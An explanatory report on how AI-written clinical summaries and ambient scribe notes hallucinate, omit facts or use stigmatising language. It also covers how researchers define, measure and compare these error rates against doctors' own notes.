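# Hallucination, omission and stigmatising language in AI-written clinical summaries, and how evaluators detect them

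## What is an AI-written clinical summary, and how can it fail?

An AI-written clinical summary is a short account of a patient's history, hospital stay or consultation that a large language model (LLM) drafts from a longer source record. An LLM is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can write or judge text when instructed. The source record is the notes or conversation transcript that a reader can check the draft against. Hospitals use these summaries mainly to save clinicians time on reading and typing, and leave clinicians to correct the model's errors.

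A draft may contain a hallucination, which is a statement that the source record does not support. It may have an omission, meaning that it leaves out clinically important information in the record. It may also contain stigmatising language, which is wording that casts doubt on, blames or demeans the patient where neutral wording could convey the same facts.

### Why clinicians want summaries

An electronic health record is the software in which a hospital keeps its notes, test results, prescriptions and letters about each patient. Nearly all US hospital systems have one. Each visit and each author adds a separate document, so the text is organised by date and author rather than by medical problem (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*). The history of one chronic illness can be spread across hundreds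 of notes.

Clinicians copy old text into new notes. Steinkamp and colleagues searched more than 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and found that 50.1% of the text was duplicated. Copying keeps useful facts in view, but it also multiplies mistakes until nobody can correct every copy. A language model that summarises such a record faithfully will repeat those mistakes. "Hallucination" therefore means a statement that departs from the record, even if the statement is true.

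Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the words already in patients' records at 730,968 emergency department visits to one Wisconsin health system. In 2006, when the records system was new, the median visit had 5 earlier notes and 1,735 words on file. By 2022 it had 359 notes and 58,662 words. At 19% of visits from January 2022 to January 2023, the notes were longer than *Moby-Dick*, which has about 206,000 words.

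That last figure is one emergency visit in five, though other papers often repeat it as "one patient in five". People who come often, and have long records, count each time they come. The median record across all of Penn Medicine's patients held only 4,285 words. But the Wisconsin count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other hospitals, so the doctor has more to read than the count includes.

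Doctors have little time to read a patient's record. An emergency physician who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes to examine each one, talk with them, enter orders and search quickly through their old notes, which doctors call a "chart biopsy". In *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, office physicians spent an average of 5.8 hours working in the record for every 8 hours of scheduled appointments, including 1.1 hours reading charts and 2.3 hours writing documentation.

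### Three products

Epic, the largest US vendor of health record software, offers tools for reading and writing clinical text. Its *AI for Clinicians* lists the three products that researchers have studied most.

The first is the chart summary, which condenses a patient's past notes for a clinician who is about to see them. Epic describes a family doctor in Louisiana who asked for a summary before a last-minute appointment and within seconds had the relevant points on screen, each linked to its source note. Some hospitals have built their own versions, such as Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, which searches notes, images and scanned documents and also attaches citations. These links help a reader check the statements in a summary, but they don't help with facts the summary omits.

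A discharge summary is the document a hospital writes at the end of a stay for whoever looks after the patient next. Much of it follows a template, but the brief hospital course is a narrative of what happened during the stay, and language models now draft this part. In a pilot at Stanford, each draft had a line on why the patient came in, an overview of the admission and a structured summary for each diagnosis, according to Stanford University (2026). Over ten weeks the tool produced 1,274 daily drafts and covered 384 discharges, and TechTarget reports that physicians used the AI text in their final document in 57% of cases.

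An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and turns the recording into a draft clinical note. Epic's version also prepares orders for tests and drugs mentioned in the conversation. Because the source record is the conversation, a reviewer needs the transcript or a good memory to check the draft, and the patient's older notes are of limited use. Scribes are attractive because they can save time. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that scribe users finished their charts up to 39% faster and cut their after-hours record work by up to 16.6%. Both figures describe the best result, not the typical one.

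### Scale of use in 2026

In February 2026 Epic reported that clinicians were using its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. The announcement does not define "use", so the number may include summaries that were displayed but not read.

Epic's August figures are different measures of use. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that Epic's summaries were in use at more than 300 health systems and its scribe in more than 70 specialties, and puts the company's share of the US acute-care market at 43.7%. Healthcare Dive's *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (2026) adds that AI in Epic's software assisted 1.4 million clinicians a month, a total that covers every AI feature, not just summaries. All of these are Epic's own counts.

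Tools that hospitals build for themselves have far fewer users. Trang (2026), in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records*, reports that 1,450 of about 7,000 eligible clinicians were using Stanford's ChatEHR in mid-January, while around 70 were testing Chart Hero at Penn. A university hospital in Brussels runs an assistant on its own servers, and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, counted 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations in the first five months of hospital-wide use. Summarising was among the most common tasks in the hospital's pilot.

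### How a language model writes a summary, and why fluent text can be wrong

The software around the model first gathers the notes and adds a written instruction. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which introduced a scoring form for AI summaries, the instruction described the model as an expert doctor and named the reader's specialty. The model receives this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary is finished.

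A token's probability depends partly on the record the model is given and partly on the text it was trained on. Usually the two agree. When the record lacks a detail or is unusual, the model can write what a note of this kind would normally contain, and the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. The procedure doesn't include checking each finished sentence against the record. A hospital can add such a check afterwards. Trang reports that Penn was considering one in January 2026, but it would make the tool slower to answer.

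A model can fill gaps in a clinical note with invented information. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* used notes with some text redacted, and reviewers found 15 cases in which a GPT model had filled in redacted information, in one example with the word "headache". They also found 11 cases with made-up details of follow-up care, such as rheumatology and neurology appointments that the original note never mentioned. Real records don't have redaction gaps, so the count of 15 is of little use as an error rate.

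Subtler errors are easier to miss. In one summary from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a doctor increased a patient's diabetes drug because of "worsening control". In the simulated record, the doctor increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. The invented reason is the one a clinician would expect. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the model wrote "severe" instead of "moderate" when describing a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), an error that could change the treatment.

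Omissions are easier to explain, because a summary has to leave out nearly everything in its source. In the scoring-form study, the median input was 2,971 words and the median summary about 330, a ninefold reduction. A summary of that length would be about 1/180 the length of the median Wisconsin emergency chart. The model therefore has to estimate how important each fact is to the summary's intended reader, and it can estimate badly. This seems harder with longer notes. Physicians in the study rated summaries of longer notes as less thorough (a correlation of −0.31), but the researchers had told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries, so the figure may not apply to a product in normal use.

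Some records were also too long for earlier models. Patterson and colleagues noted in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo accepted at most 128,000 tokens, while the median patient admitted to a general ward in 2022 had about 165,000 tokens of notes. Newer models accept more, but their summaries still have to leave some information out.

### An invented example

The following patient is invented. The source record, cut down to what matters, reads:

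> Man of 58 admitted with heart failure. No history of diabetes. Improved on intravenous furosemide. Had not taken diuretics regularly because the pharmacy is a two-hour bus journey away. Apixaban stopped after a nosebleed, to restart on 14 March. CT shows an 8 mm lung nodule; repeat scan in three months.

Furosemide is a diuretic, a drug that rids the body of excess fluid, and apixaban prevents blood clots. From this record a language model produces the following, equally invented, summary:

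> 58-year-old man with diabetes, noncompliant with diuretics, admitted with heart failure. Improved on IV furosemide. Apixaban stopped after nosebleed, restart 14 March.

Most of the summary is right, including the drug instruction with its date, and it reads like something a busy doctor would write. The diabetes is a hallucination, and in this case the record directly contradicts it. The phrase looks natural because many people with heart failure have diabetes. If the next clinician copies it forward, the false diagnosis may stay in the man's record for years.

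Leaving out the lung nodule and its repeat scan is an omission. Most small nodules turn out to be harmless, but some are early cancers, and a family doctor who has only this summary has no reason to book the scan. This is also the hardest of the errors to notice. A reader who doubts "diabetes" can look it up in the record, but nothing in the summary points to the missing nodule. To find it, the reader would have to go back through the whole record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software, which has no fixed list of claims to verify when it checks for omissions.

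"Noncompliant" is the stigmatising word. It is a different sort of failure because it is more or less accurate. The man did not take his diuretics regularly, so a program that checked only whether the record supports each statement could miss the problem. But the word implies that the fault lies in his character, and it replaces the one fact that would help, the two-hour bus journey. A clinician who reads "noncompliant" may just tell him again to take his tablets, instead of arranging delivery or a larger supply.

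### How to measure whether a method finds the errors

Clinicians can look for such errors by hand, or software can do it automatically. For either method, testers want to know how many errors it misses and how much good text it wrongly flags.

Suppose 10 of 100 summary sentences contain an error. A program flags 12 sentences as possibly wrong for a reviewer to check, and 8 of them are wrong. Recall is the share of real errors that the program flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 8 of 12, or 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free sentences that the program flags, here 4 of 90, or about 4%.

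Even with a low false alarm rate, most of a program's flags can be false when errors are rare. If the same program checks 1,000 sentences that again contain only 10 errors, it still finds 8, but it also wrongly flags about 44 of the 990 good sentences (4.4%), and precision drops from 67% to 15%. The reviewer has to check six or seven flags to find one error. Precision will therefore be higher on a test set that researchers have filled with errors than on a ward where errors are rare.

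All of these numbers assume that somebody knows which sentences are really wrong. In practice that means clinicians' judgements, and clinicians disagree. The simple percentage of agreement hides how much, because two people who both call most sentences fine will often agree by luck. Say two clinicians read the same 100 sentences and each marks 10 as wrong, with 6 of those in common. They agree on 92 sentences. If each had scattered 10 marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa, the usual correction, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

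$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters.

Lin and colleagues had two internal medicine clinicians judge how fully each of 300 sentences from patients' notes was covered in a doctor-written brief hospital course. The clinicians' agreement was 0.647, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A language model doing the same task reached 0.454 with one clinician and 0.414 with the other. The model did clearly worse than a second clinician, but its scores should be compared with 0.647 rather than 1, because the clinicians did not agree perfectly with each other.

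## What counts as a hallucination, and what as an omission?

Researchers agree on the basic definitions of a hallucination and an omission, but they disagree about what counts as support in the record and which facts are important. Their answers to these questions can change a reported error rate severalfold.

### Faithful to the record, or true of the patient

The invented patient has no history of diabetes, so a summary that lists it is wrong. If a doctor had typed "diabetes" into an earlier note by mistake, and nothing else in the record contradicted it, the summary would still be false, but it wouldn't contain a hallucination. The rubric (a written guide to what each score means) in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (PDSQI-9) has an explicit rule that raters do not mark a model down for inaccuracy when it repeats an error from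 a clinician's note.

The rule is practical because a reviewer can compare a summary with the record but usually can't compare it with the patient. It also separates two problems that need different fixes. A better model might stop inventing diagnoses, but if a wrong diagnosis was copied from the record, somebody has to correct the record. A copied error can still lead to the same needless tests and drugs as an invented one.

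Some researchers use a wider definition. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a study of how models reason about medical notes, counts claims as hallucinations if they are "unsupported by the input or medical knowledge". A check against medical knowledge might catch a copied statement that makes no medical sense, such as a tenfold overdose typed in error. It would not catch the mistyped diabetes, because many 58-year-old men with heart failure have diabetes.

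### Types of hallucination

The PDSQI-9 divides inaccurate statements into fabrications, which are entirely made up, and falsifications, which change a critical detail from the notes. In its example of a falsification, a clinician writes that the last scan or test showed no active cancer, and the model writes that the patient still has active disease.

Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, distinguish unsupported from contradicted facts in nearly the same way. They asked several models to summarise one de-identified hospital discharge report. One model gave the patient's age as 45, which appears nowhere in the report. Another wrote that he received antibiotics for 24 hours, when doctors had observed him for more than 24 hours without antibiotics.

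Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, use finer types. All of them worked for Tortus, which makes an ambient scribe. Besides fabrication, they count negation (the model reverses a clinically relevant fact), causality (it gives a speculative cause) and contextual errors (it mixes in unrelated topics). The PDSQI-9 also covers statements that are no longer correct, and suspected conditions that the model states as diagnoses. In its example, a patient has symptoms of COVID but turns out not to have it, and the summary gives COVID as the diagnosis.

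The table applies these types to the invented patient. They overlap, and a wrong negation is really one kind of falsification.

| Type | What the invented record contains | Invented sentence with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nothing about allergies | "Allergic to penicillin." |
| Falsification | An 8 mm lung nodule | "CT shows an 18 mm lung nodule." |
| Wrong negation | No history of diabetes | "Has diabetes." |
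| Wrong context or timing | Apixaban to restart on 14 March | "Apixaban restarted." |
| Invented cause | Apixaban stopped after a nosebleed | "Nosebleed caused by apixaban." |
| Hardened suspicion | A lung nodule, with a repeat scan in three months | "Lung cancer, repeat scan in three months." |

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial ambient scribes on the same 142 simulated consultations and found errors like these. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That fabrication could keep aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another case, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. One scribe attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's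 mother. In a different consultation, the same scribe recorded that the patient had undergone an ECG (a heart tracing) when reception had yet to book it.

The oddest errors come from telephone consultations, for which two of the three products wrote up physical examinations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the rash. The description may have been accurate, since the scribes were rewriting what patients had said about themselves. But a doctor who reads it later will think that a clinician saw the rash. A reviewer who checked only whether the transcript mentions a rash would miss the error.

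One error fitted none of the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a kind of splint, then immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so the scribe did not invent it, and it did not reverse a fact in the usual sense.

Clinicians also record suspicions as facts. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), checked clinician-written notes against transcripts of the same consultations. In one of the errors it describes, the remark "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis in the note.

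### How much may a summary infer?

When doctors write notes, they translate and interpret what they hear and draw conclusions from it. Researchers disagree about how much of this a model should be allowed to do.

*AgenticSum* (2026) uses a strict rule. It instructs a model judge (a language model that grades or checks text) to accept a statement only if the source contains it explicitly and unambiguously, and to reject anything that needs inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. Such a rule is sensible, since language models are very good at producing plausible inferences, and a judge with medical knowledge may pass a false statement because it sounds right.

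Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* for a looser rule that passes a statement if a trained clinician would reasonably infer it. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, and a looser rule makes such products look better. Their judge must still reject anything that contradicts the conversation and any drug, dose or test with no basis in it.

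They had a language model write notes for 100 consultations and then compared the two rules. Under the literal rule, the model judge counted an average of 35.2% of statements as hallucinations. Under the looser rule, and with a medical reference database to consult, it counted 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. This is encouraging, but these are averages, and the judge and the humans may have flagged different statements. The researchers changed the instructions and added the database at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

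The literal judge rejected some wording that was plainly fine. One patient said he took Zestril, and the judge flagged "lisinopril", the drug's generic name. It also flagged "postprandial pain" for pain after eating. No clinician would call these errors, but the judge had to reject them because its rule excludes medical knowledge.

The same consultation also shows where the looser rule goes wrong. The patient has burning pain in his upper abdomen and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, but never names a disease. Vachhani and colleagues accept "peptic ulcer disease" in the note as a reasonable inference. They call it a working diagnosis, but the note lists it without "likely" or "suspected", while the doctor is still waiting for tests. By the PDSQI-9's standard, the note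 seems to present a suspicion as a diagnosis.

They also accept two statements that are harder to defend. One is "alert, in no acute distress", which they justify by the patient's normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. The other is a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist if the symptoms persist. The doctor never mentioned a referral. Guidelines may well recommend one, but people read the plan to learn what the doctor decided.

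The PDSQI-9 gives the example of a patient who has an HbA1c of 9.2%, takes prescribed metformin, and reports not following dietary advice. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, and many people with diabetes aim for roughly 7%. Summarising this as "poorly controlled diabetes" fails the strict rule, because the reader needs medical knowledge to infer it from 9.2%, but passes the looser one, and most clinicians would surely consider it fair. If the summary keeps the number next to the phrase, a reader can quickly check the interpretation.

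But the rubric's own sample summary, which is a model answer for raters, goes further and attributes the poor control to "suboptimal adherence to treatment and lifestyle changes". The source mentions only the diet, not whether the patient took the metformin, and nobody in it states why the blood sugar is high. The dose might be too low, for example. Asgari and colleagues would classify this as an invented cause. A sensible rule would let a summary put a finding into medical terms but require support in the record for any cause, diagnosis or plan it adds.

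Readers who compare studies also need to check what "strict" means. In *AgenticSum* it means strict with the summary, which raises the hallucination count. In *One note in three*, it lowers the count, because Fox and colleagues told their strict reviewers to dismiss an alleged error if they could defend the note at all, including as justified clinical inference. When they gave one of the reviewing models a lenient instruction instead, the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5% on the same set of notes.

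### Omissions depend on the reader

*CARE* (2026) and Lin and colleagues both describe software for finding omissions, and both define an omission as an important fact that the summary does not cover in any wording. The requirement that the fact be important matters more, since doctors themselves leave out most of the record. Lin and colleagues used a language model to compare the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the brief hospital courses that doctors had written, and 63.5% of the sentences in the notes had no counterpart in the doctors' text.

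How much an omission matters depends on who will read the summary and what they have to do. The PDSQI-9 calls an omission *pertinent* if the missing information could directly affect the care that this reader gives, for instance by prompting them to act now or later, and *potentially pertinent* if the information would be useful but may not change what the reader does. Its example is a DEXA scan, which measures bone density. Leaving out the scan is a pertinent omission if a specialist has recommended it to the family doctor, who then has to arrange it, but only potentially pertinent if the specialist has already ordered it.

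This is why nobody can write a single list of required facts for a record. In the invented case, the family doctor needs to know about the lung nodule and its repeat scan. A pharmacist planning the man's medicines needs the date for restarting apixaban, and would also find it very useful to know about the two-hour bus journey.

One way to measure omissions is to check every fact. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues listed the facts established in each transcript and tested whether they appeared in the note. They acknowledge that a concise note can properly leave some of them out. Even after they cut the lists to core facts, the lists averaged between 24.8 and 32.6 items, depending on the set of consultations, compared with 24.1 in lists written by hand.

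In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check 40 expert-written notes in a similar way. Every note left out something the doctor and patient had discussed. The researchers, who work for the scribe vendor Suki AI, call this a quality gap, but they also write that two clinicians can document the same visit in materially different and equally acceptable ways. If so, an acceptable note can leave out some facts, and counting every missing fact will overstate how many notes are deficient.

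Lin and colleagues instead estimate importance from what doctors chose to include in past summaries. That comes closer to what a good summary needs, but it also copies doctors' habits. If busy doctors often forget to mention a certain kind of follow-up, the software will underrate its importance.

A third approach is to write down what makes a fact important. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to grade importance without such a rubric, the models agreed at a kappa of 0.177. With a rubric, kappa was 0.662, though the researchers had also changed the set of facts and at least one of the models. Clinicians seem to agree more closely than the models did. In *CARE*, two clinicians who marked omissions agreed at a kappa of 0.82 for hospital courses and 0.71 for consultation notes. People can apparently recognise an important omission fairly consistently, even if they can't list in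 advance what a summary must contain.

Researchers also disagree about when a note covers a fact. In *One note in three*, a fact counts as covered if it appears anywhere in the note. Other researchers count it as missing unless it is in the expected section. The second rule seems safer for a drug allergy, since a doctor in a hurry may read only the allergy list.

### Major and minor errors

Asgari and colleagues call a hallucination or an omission *major* if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and *minor* otherwise. In the invented summary, the false diabetes and the missing nodule are both major. Omitting only that the furosemide was intravenous would probably be minor, since the man is better and no longer on the drip.

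In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues use three grades of error. A *critical* error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a *supporting* error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a *peripheral* error has no plausible consequence. The usual grade was supporting when a patient said "yesterday" and the scribe wrote a calendar date.

All of these grades describe possible harm. They don't mean that anyone was harmed or that a clinician would have missed the error. Asgari and colleagues assess likelihood separately, using a risk table adapted from medical-device safety. In that table, "major" covers outcomes as bad as the death of one patient, whereas a "major hallucination" only has to be capable of changing the patient's diagnosis or care.

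### True sentences that mislead

Suppose the invented summary had dropped the restart date and read "Apixaban stopped after nosebleed." Every word would be true, but the next doctor would probably conclude that the drug had been stopped for good, and the man could go without protection against blood clots for months.

This is a major omission by the definition above, but a reviewer could easily score it as covered. Lin and colleagues give a middle grade to a source sentence that supports something in the summary but also contains a value or date the summary lacks. Their software reports only source sentences with no counterpart in the summary. The apixaban sentence would probably get the middle grade, so the missing date would go unreported.

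Das and colleagues found a real example of omission when they asked for summaries that the patient could understand. The summary from Google's Gemma 2 model mentioned a possible cancer in his shoulder and an upcoming biopsy, but left out that he already had cancer of the oesophagus. The hospital's report describes the shoulder lesion as likely metastatic, meaning that an existing cancer had probably spread. Without the earlier diagnosis, the lesion looks like a new and separate problem.

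Das and colleagues classify omissions that change the meaning as "faithfulness hallucinations", so hallucination rates based on their scheme include errors that other studies count as omissions. Their label describes how such a summary misleads, but it suggests the wrong check. A reviewer who compared "Apixaban stopped after nosebleed" with the record would find the sentence fully supported, even though it leaves out the date. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start from the record and look for the date in the summary.

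## How often do hallucinations and omissions occur, and how serious are they?

When clinicians check AI-written summaries against the record, they usually find at least one unsupported statement in a fifth to a half of them. Omissions are about as common, or more so. Most of these errors are minor, but a few could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Published rates range from 1.47% to 97%. Some tools are better than others, but much of the gap comes from what researchers count, who checks the summaries and how strict the checkers are.

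### Errors per sentence and errors per note

One of the three sentences in the invented summary contains a hallucination (the diabetes), so the hallucination rate is 33% by sentence and 100% by summary. The summary also omits one of the record's six sentences, the one about the lung nodule, so the omission rate is 17%. If the source had been a 60-sentence conversation full of greetings and small talk, the same omission would have given a rate of under 2%.

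Asgari and colleagues counted errors by sentence in notes that GPT-4 (June 2023 version) wrote from mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, varying the instructions and workflow between experiments. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those hallucinations (44%) were major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major.

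A rate of 1.47% sounds reassuring, but a clinician signs a whole note, and these notes had about 29 sentences each. If hallucinations fell on sentences at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{29} \approx 0.35$$

or roughly 35%. The true share is probably lower, because errors cluster. In one experiment, 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Nor is 35% the rate of any particular product, since the average mixes good and bad sets of instructions. The 450 notes even seem to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison.

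The 3.45% omission rate is harder to interpret because its denominator includes every spoken sentence, even small talk that no note should contain. If only half of the sentences were clinically relevant, the rate among those would be 6.9%. Counting omissions per note is more useful. Each note left out 3.8 relevant sentences on average, of which 0.6 were major. By the same random-error calculation, about 47% of notes would lack something that could change the patient's diagnosis or care.

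Asgari and colleagues report that 44% of hallucinations were major, against 16.7% of omissions, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a doctor is more likely to sign a note with a major omission than one with a major hallucination.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) had the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary. They found hallucinations in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% and omissions of clinically relevant information in 47%. Only 33% had no errors. Asgari's hallucination rate of 1.47%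 becomes 35% when converted to whole notes, which is quite close to the 42% found here.

Some of the hallucinations behind that 42% came from the test itself, because 15 of the 48 that the reviewers listed were redacted gaps the model had filled in. Without those 15, the share of summaries with a hallucination would be somewhere between 27% and 42%.

### Errors that doctors report while trying a tool

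Other error rates come from doctors who comment on drafts as they try them. This takes less effort than a systematic review and is closer to ordinary work, but doctors report only the errors they notice and bother to write down.

Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked 10 physicians at UC San Diego to try Epic's chart summaries on recent patients' records. The physicians commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers sorted the comments and counted 71 positive ones, 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or other false statements. The last two counts don't give reliable rates of omission and hallucination (31% and 3%), because nobody checked all 147 summaries against their sources, and a physician who believed a plausible false sentence would not have reported it.

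The tool also used an old model, the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own answer. The reviewers counted 27 comments about technical limits of this kind, and one physician complained that the summary covered only two notes. A current product should do better on this, but it may not do better on the other omissions, where the model did receive the note containing the missing fact. For example, one summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant.

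The discharge pilot at Stanford used a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Its software also checked each draft against the notes in several steps and added citations. In feedback on 100 of the drafts, physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026).

That 2% excludes inaccuracies. Williams and colleagues call an error a hallucination only if the correct information appears nowhere in the note, and an inaccuracy if the summary contradicts the note. By that rule, the diabetes in the invented patient's summary is an inaccuracy, because his record says he has no history of it. The Stanford pilot also counted the two separately. If "hallucination" means any statement that the record does not support, the pilot's rate could be as high as 22%.

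The 25% may be too high, because the pilot's paper counts details that the draft mentioned without enough emphasis as one of three kinds of omitted content, according to a quotation in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Those are not omissions in the usual sense. The figure could also be too low, because physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. If they ignored the worst drafts, the feedback mostly leaves those drafts out.

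In a better design, doctors rate a fixed batch of drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians agreed to rate 10 scribe drafts on each of two days, enough to cover most of their clinic notes. They had just seen the patients, so they had a good chance of noticing omissions. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes, which the researchers think is probably an undercount.

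Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026) that suggests how often unaided clinicians might miss errors in AI-written notes. Clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of the notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the automated reviewer's extra reports were probably false, so the true rate may lie between the two.

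### How strict the reviewer is

For the most recent audit, *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues collected 565 notes from three commercial scribes, most of them made in August 2026 and the rest in June. The vendors gave no version numbers, so nobody outside the companies knows which models wrote the notes.

Language models did nearly all of the checking. One model went through every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. The 618 findings that survived included many repeats, and Fox and colleagues estimate that they describe about 265 distinct errors. These errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

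The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding those errors lowers the error rate to 24.8%. The rate also depends heavily on the consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes on the mock UK consultations, which come from the same collection Asgari and colleagues used. The rate was below 20% on scenarios the researchers wrote themselves, even though most of these contained deliberate traps.

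But the reviewers' instructions made the biggest difference. On a fifth of the notes, one of the two models accepted 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one, which told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The same change in instructions raised the share of notes counted as having an error from 27.8% to 96.5%.

The choice of model also mattered. The other company's model, under the same strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of those notes.

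A review by two clinicians suggests that 31.3% is too low. Working separately, they checked samples of the findings and upheld 32 of 33. The researchers had also mixed in 13 alleged errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those to be real. However, clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them an alleged error, since these two accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. At the other extreme, a standard by which 97% of notes contain errors counts many that a busy doctor wouldn't stop to fix.

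Strictness also changes which type of error seems most common. In three earlier audits cited by Fox and colleagues, people found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In Fox and colleagues' own audit, the share was 23.1%. A model that has to refute an alleged error can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but it can nearly always produce an argument that a missing fact did not need to be in the note. The strict reviewers accepted 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. If they had accepted both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest group.

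The disagreement almost disappears when the studies are compared by the share of notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and physicians reported omissions in 18% of their own scribe drafts.

### Comparison with notes that doctors write

Doctors' summaries contain errors too, so a hospital deciding whether to use AI needs to know whose errors are worse. The strongest comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covered 100 stays of three to six days at UCSF. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, wrote a narrative of each stay from the notes. Physicians checked the model's narrative and the original doctor's against those notes, without knowing who had written each narrative.

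One study found an average of 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per doctor's summary. Most of the difference was in omissions, which averaged 1.75 per AI summary and 0.86 per doctor's summary. The AI summaries also had more inaccuracies (0.93 against 0.65). Hallucinations were rare in both, at 0.23 per AI summary and 0.31 per doctor's summary, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the statements counted as hallucinations in the doctors' summaries may have been true, because a doctor who has treated the patient can know things that nobody wrote down.

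*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the Netherlands. The study tested unedited drafts from Epic's discharge tool, running on GPT-4o from 2024, for 292 hospital stays. Blinded clinicians rated the drafts as less complete than the doctors' summaries but about equally correct. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries for routine care, compared with 95.5% of the doctors', and both rejected 9 (3.1%) of the AI summaries.

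AI text had more errors than doctors' text in some comparisons but not in others. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters noted 11 inaccuracies or other false statements in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that NYU Langone physicians changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text when they revised hospital courses toward a quality standard. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison of AI scribes and physicians by Palm and colleagues (2025), which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes from the same visits.

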